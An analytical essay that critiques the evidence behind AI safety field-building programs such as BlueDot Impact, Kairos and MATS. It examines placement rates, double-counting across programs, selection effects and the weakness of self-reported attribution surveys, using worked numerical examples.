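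BlueDot Impact expects its newer courses to have more impact because it now pays trained discussion leaders, sets exercises and tracks attendance. The teaching may well be better, but the students have also changed. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth, so many early students had probably heard of the course from people who already cared about AI risk. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses since then. If 36% of them worked on AI safety, as in 2022, that would be about 3,600 people. In a 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that "two to three thousand" people work full-time on making AI go well. So the 2022 rate can't have held for everyone who came later, even allowing for recent graduates who are still looking for work.

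### The claim of 25% within six months

BlueDot Impact currently claims that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't seem to have published the method behind that figure. Its report on 2023 includes testimonials but no placement rate. In its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, staff called it "very difficult" to measure directly whether graduates were having more impact, and focused on how to improve the course.

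The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot Impact's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, nearly everyone in the field by Erwan's estimate. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the web page for one of its courses, lists the number of its trainees now working on making AI go well as "100s", which is under 10% of the 10,000 if it means fewer than a thousand.

Both statements could be true. The 25% might cover only recent graduates, or only those who answered a survey, and "graduates" may be a much smaller group than the people who started a course. Impactful roles might include biosecurity, which BlueDot Impact also teaches, or government jobs that only partly involve AI. The six-month limit can't explain the gap, since extending it could only add people. Unless we know which group the 25% is based on and how "impactful roles" was defined, it can't be compared with the 36%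 from 2022 or used to estimate how many people the courses bring in.

American universities have just as much reason to present their results favorably, but they often publish this information in a sentence or two. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that 93% of graduates who planned to work, serve in the military or volunteer had accepted a position within six months. It adds that it has verifiable information on the plans of 70% of its 2024–25 bachelor's graduates, a share it calls its knowledge rate. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* breaks the knowledge rate down further. The college verified outcomes for 192 of 294 graduates (65%), 66 of them through a survey and 126 through LinkedIn and other sources. UW-Madison's 93% still leaves out graduates with other plans, but readers can see that.

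### Student groups

Student groups rarely publish how many people reach each stage of their programs. One of the more detailed accounts is *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, in which Yixiong and Parv describe the 2024–25 academic year of the group they help run at Georgia Tech. More than 160 students applied to its six-week introductory course, which had 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 places.

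They estimate that over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but that fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members. The second figure is the conversion rate, and with at most 128 students, it means no more than about 25 engaged members. Quoting only the 90% would make the course look far more effective at producing committed members than it is, because that figure covers only people who are already involved. Surveys that ask people already in the field what brought them there have the same limitation, since they leave out everyone who had the same experience and went elsewhere.

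The group also ran study sessions on ARENA's material. Eight people had joined, and most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers after graduating. About half of those who entered the group's track at a campus hackathon later took the introductory course or became engaged members. These figures cover only plans and involvement, which come several steps before a job in the field.

Yixiong and Parv consider the groups at Harvard and MIT the best at building a reputation. No conversion rate for either seems to be public, and the evidence for them is mostly individual careers like Kaufman's. One reason may be how long students take to enter the field. An organizer at the University of Chicago, commenting on the Georgia Tech account, guessed that a very junior student needs at least three years to reach an organization that does good research. By then the organizers who taught that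 student have usually graduated, and their successors may not know whom to look up. Groups could solve this by keeping a list of past members, searching for them every year, and passing the list on to each new set of organizers.

### The Kairos retrospective

The organizations that support student groups are better placed to follow up with people because they have paid staff. Kairos counts around 80 past participants in core AI safety jobs, a figure it calls conservative. It says that Kairos was "the primary mediator" of the journey into AI safety for a very large fraction of them.

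Kairos gives three reasons for believing this: its programs focus on people at the start of the funnel, many of the 80 had taken part only in Kairos programs, and it surveys participants before and after. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Pathfinder's participants are interested enough in AI safety to run student groups about it, and SPAR accepts fewer than one applicant in ten and teaches research rather than introducing people to the subject. The second makes it less likely that another program was responsible, but someone with no other training could still have found a job on their own. The surveys might help resolve this, but Kairos hasn't published their results alongside the claim.

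Kairos also doesn't report how many participants the 80 came from. In the autumn 2025 round alone, its programs had 309 SPAR mentees and 65 Pathfinder fellows, or 374 people if nobody did both. 80 is 21% of 374, but there were several other rounds, so the true rate is lower. If there were 1,000 past participants, it would be 8%.

Even a correct total would mix people who have had time to find a job with people who have barely started. Kairos's estimate of 5 to 9 months to impact covers only its most promising participants, roughly the top 10% at SPAR and the top 30% at Pathfinder. The others presumably take longer, if they have an impact at all. A separate rate for each round, measured a year or more after it ended, would be much easier to interpret. Kairos used its historical program data, so it should be able to calculate these rates.

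The denominator also has to cover the same programs as the 80. Kairos took over SPAR and the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops, from other people, and it took over the funding of university organizers from Open Philanthropy. If the 80 include people who attended before these transfers, the denominator must include everyone else who attended then. The 80 could also be too low. Pathfinder trains organizers, so the students that funded groups exist to recruit may not appear in Kairos's data even if they later entered the field.

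### Counting the same person several times

Daniel, a hypothetical student, joins the Georgia Tech group and takes its introductory course. He then becomes a mentee in SPAR, which Kairos runs, goes to MATS and takes a job at a safety nonprofit. The student group, Kairos and MATS can each record him as one placement. BlueDot Impact might reasonably mention him too, because the group adapted its course from BlueDot Impact's, as roughly 100 student groups had done by 2024, including those at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford.

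If each person who enters the field appears in the records of k programs on average, the programs' combined placement count is k times the number of people. Five programs that each report 100 placements have placed 500 people if no one is counted twice, but only 200 if k is 2.5. Clay's count of people who did more than one fellowship leaves out introductory courses and student groups. Including these would raise k considerably, because many fellows first learn about the field through them.

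Some of this overlap is deliberate. Kairos runs workshops because it considers them the best way to move people who already know about AI safety into full-time work on it, so another program, a friend or a book will usually have reached each participant first. BlueDot Impact's online event announcement, *Inside Pivotal*, lists MATS among the places where past fellows of Pivotal, a London research fellowship, have gone. When one of those fellows later takes a job, both programs can count the same person.

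Adding up the programs' effects can give the wrong total even if each effect is estimated carefully. Suppose Daniel went through the student group, SPAR and MATS, and would have given up if any of them had been missing. Each program has an effect of one entrant, so the sum is three, but the field gained only one. If any one of the programs would have been enough, each has an effect of zero, and the sum is zero, though the three together brought him in. Giving each program a third of the credit makes the total correct, but a funder deciding whether to close MATS needs to know whether Daniel would have entered the field without it, and can't learn that from the one-third share.

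Removing duplicates is much simpler than dividing credit, but it requires a shared list of people. Kairos's Talent Commons database could provide one, and Kairos hopes it will also help track the impact of field-building programs. People can opt out, and if those who leave the field are the most likely to do so, the list will have the same gap as the alumni surveys.

Until such a list exists, the size of the field offers a rough check on the total placements that programs report. BlueDot Impact earlier estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and Erwan's more recent estimate is 2,000 to 3,000. Unless many people left between the two estimates, no more than about 1,000 can have entered.

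## How much of the result is due to whom the programs select?

Most BlueDot Impact students who had entered the field by 2024 already wanted to when they applied. Fellowships attract many people like that and admit few of them. In 2026 MATS offered places to about one applicant in 17. It looked for research ability, relevant experience and good references, all of which would help someone get an AI safety job with or without MATS. Selection therefore probably accounts for a large part of the difference in career outcomes between a fellowship's graduates and the people it rejects. Outsiders can't tell how large, because no program has published what its rejected applicants went on to do.

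### Dividing the gap

With Y(1) as the outcome with the program and Y(0) as the outcome without it, the gap between the people a program admits and the people it rejects is

average Y(1) of the admitted − average Y(0) of the rejected.

Now subtract the average Y(0) of the admitted, which is how they would have done without the program, and add it back. The total stays the same, but it splits into two parts:

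[average Y(1) of the admitted − average Y(0) of the admitted] + [average Y(0) of the admitted − average Y(0) of the rejected].

The left bracket is the program's effect on the people it admitted. The right bracket is the selection effect, which is how much better the admitted applicants would have done than the rejected ones if nobody had attended.

To see how large the selection effect can be, suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship. Of these, 200 are committed to AI safety, and 70% of them will enter the field whether or not they are admitted. The other 800 are less sure, and 10% of them will enter. The fellowship admits 100 people, 80 of them committed, and has no effect on whether anyone enters the field.

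| | Committed | Others | Total entering the field | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted (100) | 56 of 80 enter | 2 of 20 enter | 58 | 58% |
| Rejected (900) | 84 of 120 enter | 78 of 780 enter | 162 | 18% |

The organizers could truthfully report that their graduates were three times as likely to work in AI safety as the people they turned down, even though the whole 40-point gap would be due to selection. If the fellowship instead raised every participant's chance by 10 points, the placement rate would be 68% and the gap 50 points, of which the program would have caused only 10. A funder who saw only the rates of 68% for graduates and 18% for rejected applicants could not tell how much of the gap the program caused.

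Comparing participants with rejected applicants can also overstate a program's effect if rejection drives people out of the field, because the rejected applicants then do worse than they would have if the program had never existed. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC (2023), an AI safety researcher, mentions a few people who gave up on the field after MATS and another program rejected them.

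### Better applicants, higher rates

The placement rate can rise even if the program itself stays the same. Suppose the organizers of the useless fellowship get better at spotting commitment and admit 95 committed people instead of 80. Their placement rate rises from 58% to 67%, nearly as much as if the program had raised everyone's chances by 10 points.

Selection makes it hard to judge a program by the trend in its outcomes. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports 878 applicants for cohort 7.0, which started in 2025, and 2,210 for the summer 2026 cohort. With two and a half times as many applicants to choose from, MATS could probably have raised its placement rate without improving the program itself.

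Organizers who want a high placement rate have a reason to admit the people most likely to succeed without help. This practice, called cream-skimming, has also been a problem in government job-training programs. It can raise a program's placement rate while reducing its effect. Suppose a fellowship raises the share of committed people who enter the field from 70% to 75%, and the share of others from 10% to 30%. Admitting 100 committed people would produce a placement rate of 75% and 5 additional entrants, while admitting 100 others would produce a placement rate of 30% and 20 additional entrants.

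MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd, its director, says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every hire to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. He also argues that strong applicants with a better option, such as a job at a safety organization, would presumably take it. This reasonably suggests that most fellows had no such offer when they started, but they might have received one a few months later. The argument is therefore better evidence that MATS speeds up careers than that it changes where people end up. Speeding up careers could still be the better use of money if the best researchers do far more valuable work than average ones.

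### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (2026) ran 31 analyses of its own admissions in May, which show in unusual detail whom a program selects. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then graded these applicants, and 804 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors. (MATS elsewhere gives about 600 for this stage, probably counting only its main track, empirical research, which had 638.) Mentors ranked 189 people as acceptable. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

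For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the research they wanted to do. Good work in a distant field therefore earned 60% of the credit that equally good work in a closely related field would have. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also favors people already close to the field.

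MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that mentors ranked 0.9% of empirical applicants in the lowest fifth of scores and 28.7% of those in the highest. Most of that difference arises because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Mentors often followed their own criteria when ranking the applicants who reached them. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a typical correlation of only about 0.20 between the score and a mentor group's ranking.

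The score had no component for commitment to AI safety, so MATS assessed that separately by having applicants rank several risks from AI and comparing their order with a reference ranking. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to the reference and 3.8% of the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. Earlier involvement in AI safety predicted mentors' choices much less well. MATS counted how many kinds of involvement each applicant listed, such as courses and research programs. The count had an AUC of 0.525, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom mentors ranked has a higher count than a randomly chosen person whom they did not. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction. For the length of time someone had been involved, the AUC was 0.597, based on the 1,235 people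 who gave a usable answer.

MATS may select for commitment more than a count of activities suggests. The count is a crude measure, since someone with one serious program behind them can look the same as someone with several superficial ones, and few people apply to an alignment fellowship without some interest in the subject. Other parts of the application are better evidence of how people would have fared without MATS. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the cohort before this one, 32 of the 86 fellows with both referees and later ratings on record had a referee at an AI safety organization, so more than a third already knew someone in the field well enough to ask for a reference.

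Many applicants had also applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 people mentors ranked, or 46%. A few may have been fellows in an earlier cohort, but MATS admits so few people that it had probably rejected most of them. People who apply again after a rejection are also likely to keep looking for other ways into the field.

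### Do the scores predict later success?

Selecting on MATS's scores would matter little if they had nothing to do with how people turn out, and some of MATS's own results seem to point that way. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. MATS sums this up as less than 25%, which is true only of the first cohort. Each calculation included fewer than 70 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is chance. MATS calls fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

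A commercial coding test did even worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test helped predict admission, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings in the same cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS now recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS also had an outside measure of applicants, a five-hour research engineering test set by Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly recruit fellows through one of MATS's mentor groups. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between MATS's score and the test score among the 87 people who completed the test, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26.

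These correlations are probably too low, because MATS could calculate them only for people who had already passed several rounds of selection. A fellow who got in with a poor coding result must have impressed the reviewers in some other way, perhaps with excellent earlier research, and may well do as good work as a fellow who did well on the test. So the test could look useless among fellows even if it is informative about applicants in general. MATS acknowledges that the narrow range of scores is a problem for the five-hour test. The mentors' ratings have the same problem.

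Even a score that only weakly predicts success produces a large selection effect when a program admits so few people. Suppose MATS had admitted the top 5.7% of applicants by score alone, and that scores followed a bell curve. The people it admitted would have scored about two standard deviations above the average applicant. If the correlation between the score and success without MATS were only 0.3, then even without attending they would have done 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That would put a typical fellow ahead of about 73% of applicants. Mentors make the final choice, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

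Publications are easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow later published. MATS expects these AUCs to be too high because it calculated them on the same fellows it had used to fit the model, as few as 21 in one cohort. In the two most recent of these cohorts, the best predictor was how reviewers had rated the applicant's existing publications. Fellows would therefore have written some of their post-MATS papers, or others in their place, without the program.

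Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS changed its admissions process and had more applicants to choose from. Either better selection made little difference, or mentors graded fellows against others they had recently met. These ratings and publication records don't cover rejected applicants, so MATS can't use them to measure its selection effect. It would need to find out what rejected applicants are doing now, and those it nearly admitted would make the best comparison.

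### Would the most committed fellows have entered anyway?

In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have attended without a stipend. The September 2026 audit treats this as possibly the most important finding in the report. It argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so the results MATS reports as its achievements may reflect whom it selects.

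However, the alumni were comparing MATS with a stipend to MATS without one, and in both cases they would have had a mentor, an office and colleagues. To know whether they would have entered the field anyway, we need to compare MATS with no MATS. Alumni who were willing to forgo the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, may even have expected to gain a great deal from the program, or they may just have had savings.

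Being motivated doesn't get someone a mentor or a job. In the same survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 63% had met a research collaborator there. One alum who still had no AI safety job wrote that they had been applying for years to any that fit their circumstances, and had started to doubt that they would make much difference. Many of the 567 people who applied to MATS again are probably in a similar position.

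The 30% is also only about 22 of the 72 respondents, while 56 were working on alignment. Even if all 22 were among the 56 and would have got there without MATS, we would learn nothing from the question about the other 34. Still, the audit is right that commitment of this kind makes a person more likely to enter the field by another route, especially now that there are so many programs. The answers are some evidence that MATS has a positive selection effect, but poor evidence of its size.

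### How well can anyone judge promise?

Selection depends on judging people early, and the only direct test of such judgments in AI safety is small and informal. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* ends with results from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking them up. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people now rated highest had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

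The average shows only that the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation is more informative, because most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the early and late ratings each had a standard deviation s, their correlation r would satisfy

1.37² = 2s²(1 − r).

With s = 1, r is 0.06, so the early ratings would have been almost worthless. With s = 1.5, r is 0.58, which would be quite good for a single meeting. Both values of s fit the claim that most ratings fell between 5 and 8, so we can't tell from the published figures how useful the early ratings were.

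The exercise could overstate or understate how accurate early judgments are. The researcher guessed the early ratings years later, knowing how people had turned out, which probably made the two sets of ratings more similar. But some people do improve or lose interest, so a changed rating isn't always a mistake. A program that reads a full application, sets tests and calls referees should also judge people more accurately than someone relying on one conversation.

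Noisy judgment helps evaluators compare applicants near the cutoff. If organizers can barely distinguish the applicant just above it from the one just below, the two would probably have had similar careers without the program. Fellows as a group still differ greatly from rejected applicants as a group, because even organizers with noisy judgment can tell an experienced researcher from someone who has never written code.

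### Screening as a service

Choosing well is also useful in itself because it saves employers some of the work of hiring. Graduates seem to think that employers pay attention to participation in these programs. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. A stronger résumé may only help one good candidate beat another, but the field gains if it leads the employer to hire someone better or spend less time searching.

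Employers could say whether that happens. An evaluator would contact the hiring manager soon after each hire, while they still remember the search, and ask four things:

- who else was on the final shortlist, and how close they were
- what the organization would have done if the graduate hadn't applied
- how many hours staff spent on the search
- what they would have paid to find the same person another way

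The evaluator should also ask whether graduates skip any part of the hiring process. If they go through the same interviews and tests as everyone else, the fellowship has saved the employer little beyond the work of finding them. Hiring managers may, out of politeness, overstate the value of a program that sends them candidates, so it would help to check their answers against records of how long similar jobs stayed open when no graduate applied.

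For the savings alone to justify a fellowship, employers would have to save about $51,000 per hire, given Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each extra fellow and assuming 80% of fellows get jobs in the field. That could be realistic for a senior post that would otherwise stay empty for months, but it seems high for a junior one. Some employers also do much of the screening themselves. The 87 applicants who took the five-hour test from Anthropic and OpenAI spent up to 435 hours on it in total, and the companies marked six of them for offers.

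If screening is the main benefit, programs could provide much of it more cheaply. MATS already has scores for about 2,000 people from a single round, and with their permission it could pass on the details of people it narrowly rejects to hiring employers. These referrals would lack the evidence gained from watching someone work for weeks, which is probably the most informative part, so it would be worth asking employers how much they rely on mentors' references compared with admission to the program.

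## Can graduates and researchers say what made the difference to their careers?

Programs can ask their graduates what they would have done without the program. This method, called self-reported attribution, costs far less than finding a comparison group. Programs use it with their own alumni, and funders use it with people who already work in the field. The answers show which experiences people remember as important, and sometimes how those experiences helped, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people a program brought into the field. In two of three experiments on American employment programs, economists found essentially no relation between what participants said and the program's effect on similar people.

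### What MATS asked its alumni

In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about their publications as well as their jobs. It reported that 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (This is a separate result from the 78% who were working on alignment.)

Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to use because "possibly" is a weak claim. Most papers possibly would not have happened if the author had spent that summer differently. Suppose "possibly" meant a 20% chance that the paper would not exist, and "probably" meant 70%. MATS would then be responsible for about 16% of the papers if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", and about 55% if everyone chose "probably". MATS could show which is closer by publishing the two counts separately.

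The question was also about a particular publication. A fellow who had instead gone to another program or stayed in a doctorate might have written a different paper of the same quality. In that case, the publication would not exist without MATS, but its author would have published just as much without the program.

The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* lists skills (32 respondents), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21), one-on-one support from MATS staff (13) and other reasons (6). Skills were the most common answer, but alumni gave 75 answers about résumés, connections and references, so being known and vouched for may have mattered more to them than anything they learned. We can't be sure, because one person could give several of these answers.

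There are 126 answers from at least 106 people, which is few for a question that allows more than one answer per person. Many alumni may have skipped it. MATS treated missing data as negative answers, so someone who left the question blank looks the same in the data as someone who thought none of the reasons applied.

Even a full set of answers would show how MATS helped, but not how much difference it made. An alum could truthfully report better skills, a stronger résumé and a good reference, even if they would have got the same job without MATS. MATS acknowledges this and describes the answers as the alum's subjective view, not a controlled estimate.

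Alumni also have reasons to overstate how much a program helped them. Many are grateful, and some still work with their mentors. The 30 who said MATS had strengthened their résumé benefit if employers think well of the program.

### How Coefficient Giving surveyed the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving ran large surveys of people who were already doing valuable work, or seemed likely to, to find out what had led them there. It used the results to judge its own grants.

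For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and several other areas to recommend people whose careers seemed especially valuable and who had come to its attention, or risen in its estimation, since mid-2017. As a guide, it told advisers to imagine that someone was about to be permanently barred from the field, and to recommend that person if preventing this was worth giving up a one-time $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favorite organization.

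Open Philanthropy offered $200 for a questionnaire that it guesses took about three hours. It sent 242 invitations and received 217 replies (90%), about twice the response rate of the 2024 MATS survey, so nonresponse can't have distorted the results much. The invitation list is a bigger concern, because advisers could only recommend people they knew, and some advisers worked at organizations that the questionnaire asked about.

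Respondents answered an open-ended main question by listing anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above the "default outcome" for their peers. They then picked the four factors that had raised it most. Open Philanthropy defined peers as people with similar abilities and a similar start in life, such as siblings or classmates, but not necessarily the same altruistic interests.

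This baseline differs from Y(0), which is what the same person would have done without the program. A researcher whose brother became an accountant can rightly list her student group as one of the things that set her apart from him, even if she was so interested in AI that she would have found the field without the group. Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry about replaceability while they were brainstorming and asked about it later in the questionnaire. Its count of top-four answers is not adjusted for replaceability.

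Respondents gave 867 answers. About 38% of the answers named a particular organization, person, piece of writing, forum or group. The other answers included medical school, a supportive family and a generally altruistic mindset.

### What 329 people named in 2023

The 2023 survey covered 329 people, including AI company employees, AI safety organization staff and promising early-career people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists the influences that respondents most often named, unprompted, among their top four. The table shows the leading influences and some lower-ranked training programs.

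| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, online version | 5 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that the capacity-building team was funding, but each person had four chances to name one. If each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being a funded program or organization, 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of people would name at least one. So the 60% is compatible with about four-fifths of the influences being things the team did not fund, such as a partner or a book. The share would also rise if the team funded more of the organizations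 that people already named.

The essay describes other problems. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, which were probably more likely to suggest people they had helped. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought funded programs to mind. The team tries to correct for some of this in its own decisions, but the percentages in the table are uncorrected counts divided by 329.

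The results are also old. They mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The essay's author thinks that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. The 2% for MATS is weak evidence about the program today, because it was new and small when these respondents were choosing careers. People also need time to become established enough for a funder to survey them. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that this takes two to four years after someone first hears of the ideas.

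The ranking also depends on how broad each category is. "University groups" covers every student group that anyone named, while MATS is a single program. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, his overview of the 2020 survey, Eli Rose reports that groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40–55% of the impact that respondents credited to all effective altruism groups. The 25% is therefore not a good reason to fund a new group at an average university.

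Open Philanthropy also tried to account for some careers mattering more than others. In 2020 it had advisers weight each respondent by the expected value of their career. This is reasonable if a few people do most of the good, but it adds more guesswork. The weighting also raised OpenAI's ranking considerably, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer with increasing their impact. A field-building program would count a job at an AI company as an outcome, but these respondents were crediting it as a cause of their impact.

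### Why these surveys give no success rate

Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". Like the Georgia Tech group's 90% figure, they leave out nearly everyone who had the same experiences and then did something else, so a funder can't use them to work out what share of a program's participants enter the field.

The number of participants would give us a success rate, but we would still need to know how similar people fared without the program. Suppose that 2,000 people work in the field, 500 of whom (25%) were once in a student group, and that 100,000 people of similar ability and interests work elsewhere. The table shows two possible scenarios.

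| | 5% of those outside the field had been in a group | 25% of those outside the field had been in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who entered the field | 500 of 5,500 (9.1%) | 500 of 25,500 (2.0%) |
| Others who entered the field | 1,500 of 96,500 (1.6%) | 1,500 of 76,500 (2.0%) |

A survey of people in the field would find 25% in both worlds. In the left column, group members were about six times as likely to enter the field as other people. In the right column, membership made no difference at all. (Even the gap on the left could be a selection effect, if people who were already worried about AI were more likely to join a group.)

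Medical researchers deal with this problem by asking people without a disease the same questions as people who have it. A funder could likewise survey people who took an introductory course or went to a conference some years ago and then chose another career. If they mentioned student groups as often as AI safety researchers do, the 25% figure would be very weak evidence that the groups made a difference. These people would be harder to find and less eager to reply, but paying them $200 would probably persuade many of them.

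Leaving these people out also hides harm. In 2020, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the total for all but a few influences, but anyone a student group had put off completely would not have received the questionnaire.

### How the question changes the answer

Open Philanthropy asked about influences in several ways in 2020, so readers can see how much the results depend on the question. Besides the open question, it showed respondents a list of 34 organizations, works and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. It scored slight help as 1 point, help as 3 and a lot of help as 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance.

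Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Local and student groups ranked first or joint first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh on the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organization, work or group among their top factors and later ranking a different one above it when choosing from the list.

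Rose suspects that people who are asked whether an organization helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. A list can also remind them of real help they had forgotten. He found no clear reason to prefer one method and recommends giving them equal weight. The rankings differ enough between methods that I would not rely on any ordering that appears under only one.

The same is true of surveys by other organizations. The *EA Survey* goes to people involved in effective altruism and is much less selective than Coefficient Giving's surveys. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, but 58.0% named 80,000 Hours among the things that were important in getting them involved. Personal contact came next at 44.0%, and since the two add up to more than 100%, people could choose more than one. A year later, Coefficient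 Giving asked respondents for up to four influences without giving them a list, and 20% named 80,000 Hours. The survey populations also differ, but any of the three figures, 13.5%, 20% or 58.0%, could appear in a fundraising document as the share of people whom 80,000 Hours influenced.

A newer *EA Survey* dates from 2024. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) lists "We performed well in the EA survey" among its key updates and describes itself as still highly influential in getting people involved and helping them have an impact. This fairly describes what people in the movement remember. But the survey, like Coefficient Giving's, leaves out people who did not stay involved, and it covers people working on global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI.

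### When several programs each made the difference

Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he also names several other influences. People who already cared about AI safety nudged him toward it. Personal grants let him work on it without worrying about money and, he says, left him with "no excuse". People he met in the Bay Area, including his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start an organization. Donors then gave him the starting capital to try.

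He doesn't go that far about anyone else. But Apollo could hardly have started without capital either, and he might never have applied to MATS without the grants. If the grants, MATS and the capital were all necessary, the grantmaker, MATS and the donors could each claim full credit for Apollo, like the three programs that the hypothetical Daniel needed. Adding up their claims would count Apollo three times.

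More generally, suppose that n supporters each contributed to an outcome, and that without any one of them the outcome would have failed with probability c. Their individual claims add up to

n × c.

With five supporters and a c of 80%, the claims add up to four outcomes when there was only one. This happens even though nobody has exaggerated, because each claim is about removing one supporter while the others stay, so the claims overlap. Each supporter's cost figure is also too low, because it divides only that supporter's spending by a success that all five paid for.

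Other careers in the essay follow the same pattern. Adam Kaufman thinks the Harvard group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. He also thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, and that interning at Redwood was necessary for it. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, ranks seven influences by importance. He puts his student effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last, below an unsuccessful application to another organization. He ranks a MATS reading group fifth because it led him to the research phase, which he says kicked off his career. A MATS survey would probably record him as a success for the program, which he is, but it would not show the other influences he lists.

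When Open Philanthropy counted answers in 2020, it sometimes divided the credit. If someone named coaching from 80,000 Hours, for example, half went to the organization and half to the coach. The proportions are a judgment call, and like Daniel's one-third shares, they don't show a funder what would happen if the coaching stopped.

Surveys work better when the question matches the funder's decision. A donor considering whether to close MATS should ask alumni what they would have done if MATS had not existed but everything else had. Coefficient Giving funds many of the programs that people name together, so when it judges its whole budget, it should ask what people would have done if none of those programs had existed. The two answers will often be very different, especially for people who attended three or four programs, and neither can be worked out from a list of top influences.

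### Do participants' estimates match experiments?

All of these surveys assume that people can judge what would have happened to them otherwise. The best tests of this assumption come from experiments in which organizers randomly chose who could join a program. The difference in outcomes between the people admitted and those turned away then measures the program's effect, and researchers can compare it with participants' own estimates.

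In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) compared participants' own assessments with experimental estimates for three American employment programs: the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, the National Supported Work Demonstration and Connecticut's Jobs First program. All three had surveyed participants about whether the program had helped them. Nobody can observe the effect on one person, so the economists used the experiments to estimate how the effect varied between kinds of participant. They then checked whether those likely to have gained more also gave more favorable answers.

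The job training and supported work experiments showed essentially no relationship. Jobs First showed a modest one, mainly among older participants, and the economists suspect that its question was better worded. They conclude that evaluations relying on the existing questions deserve little confidence.

Participants' answers did follow a pattern, though. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, an earlier paper by the same economists on the job training experiment alone, found that people gave the program more credit when they had received more intensive services, when they were doing well afterward, and when their situation had improved since they joined. Participants seem to infer that the help worked from limited evidence, namely that they got a lot of it and things went well.

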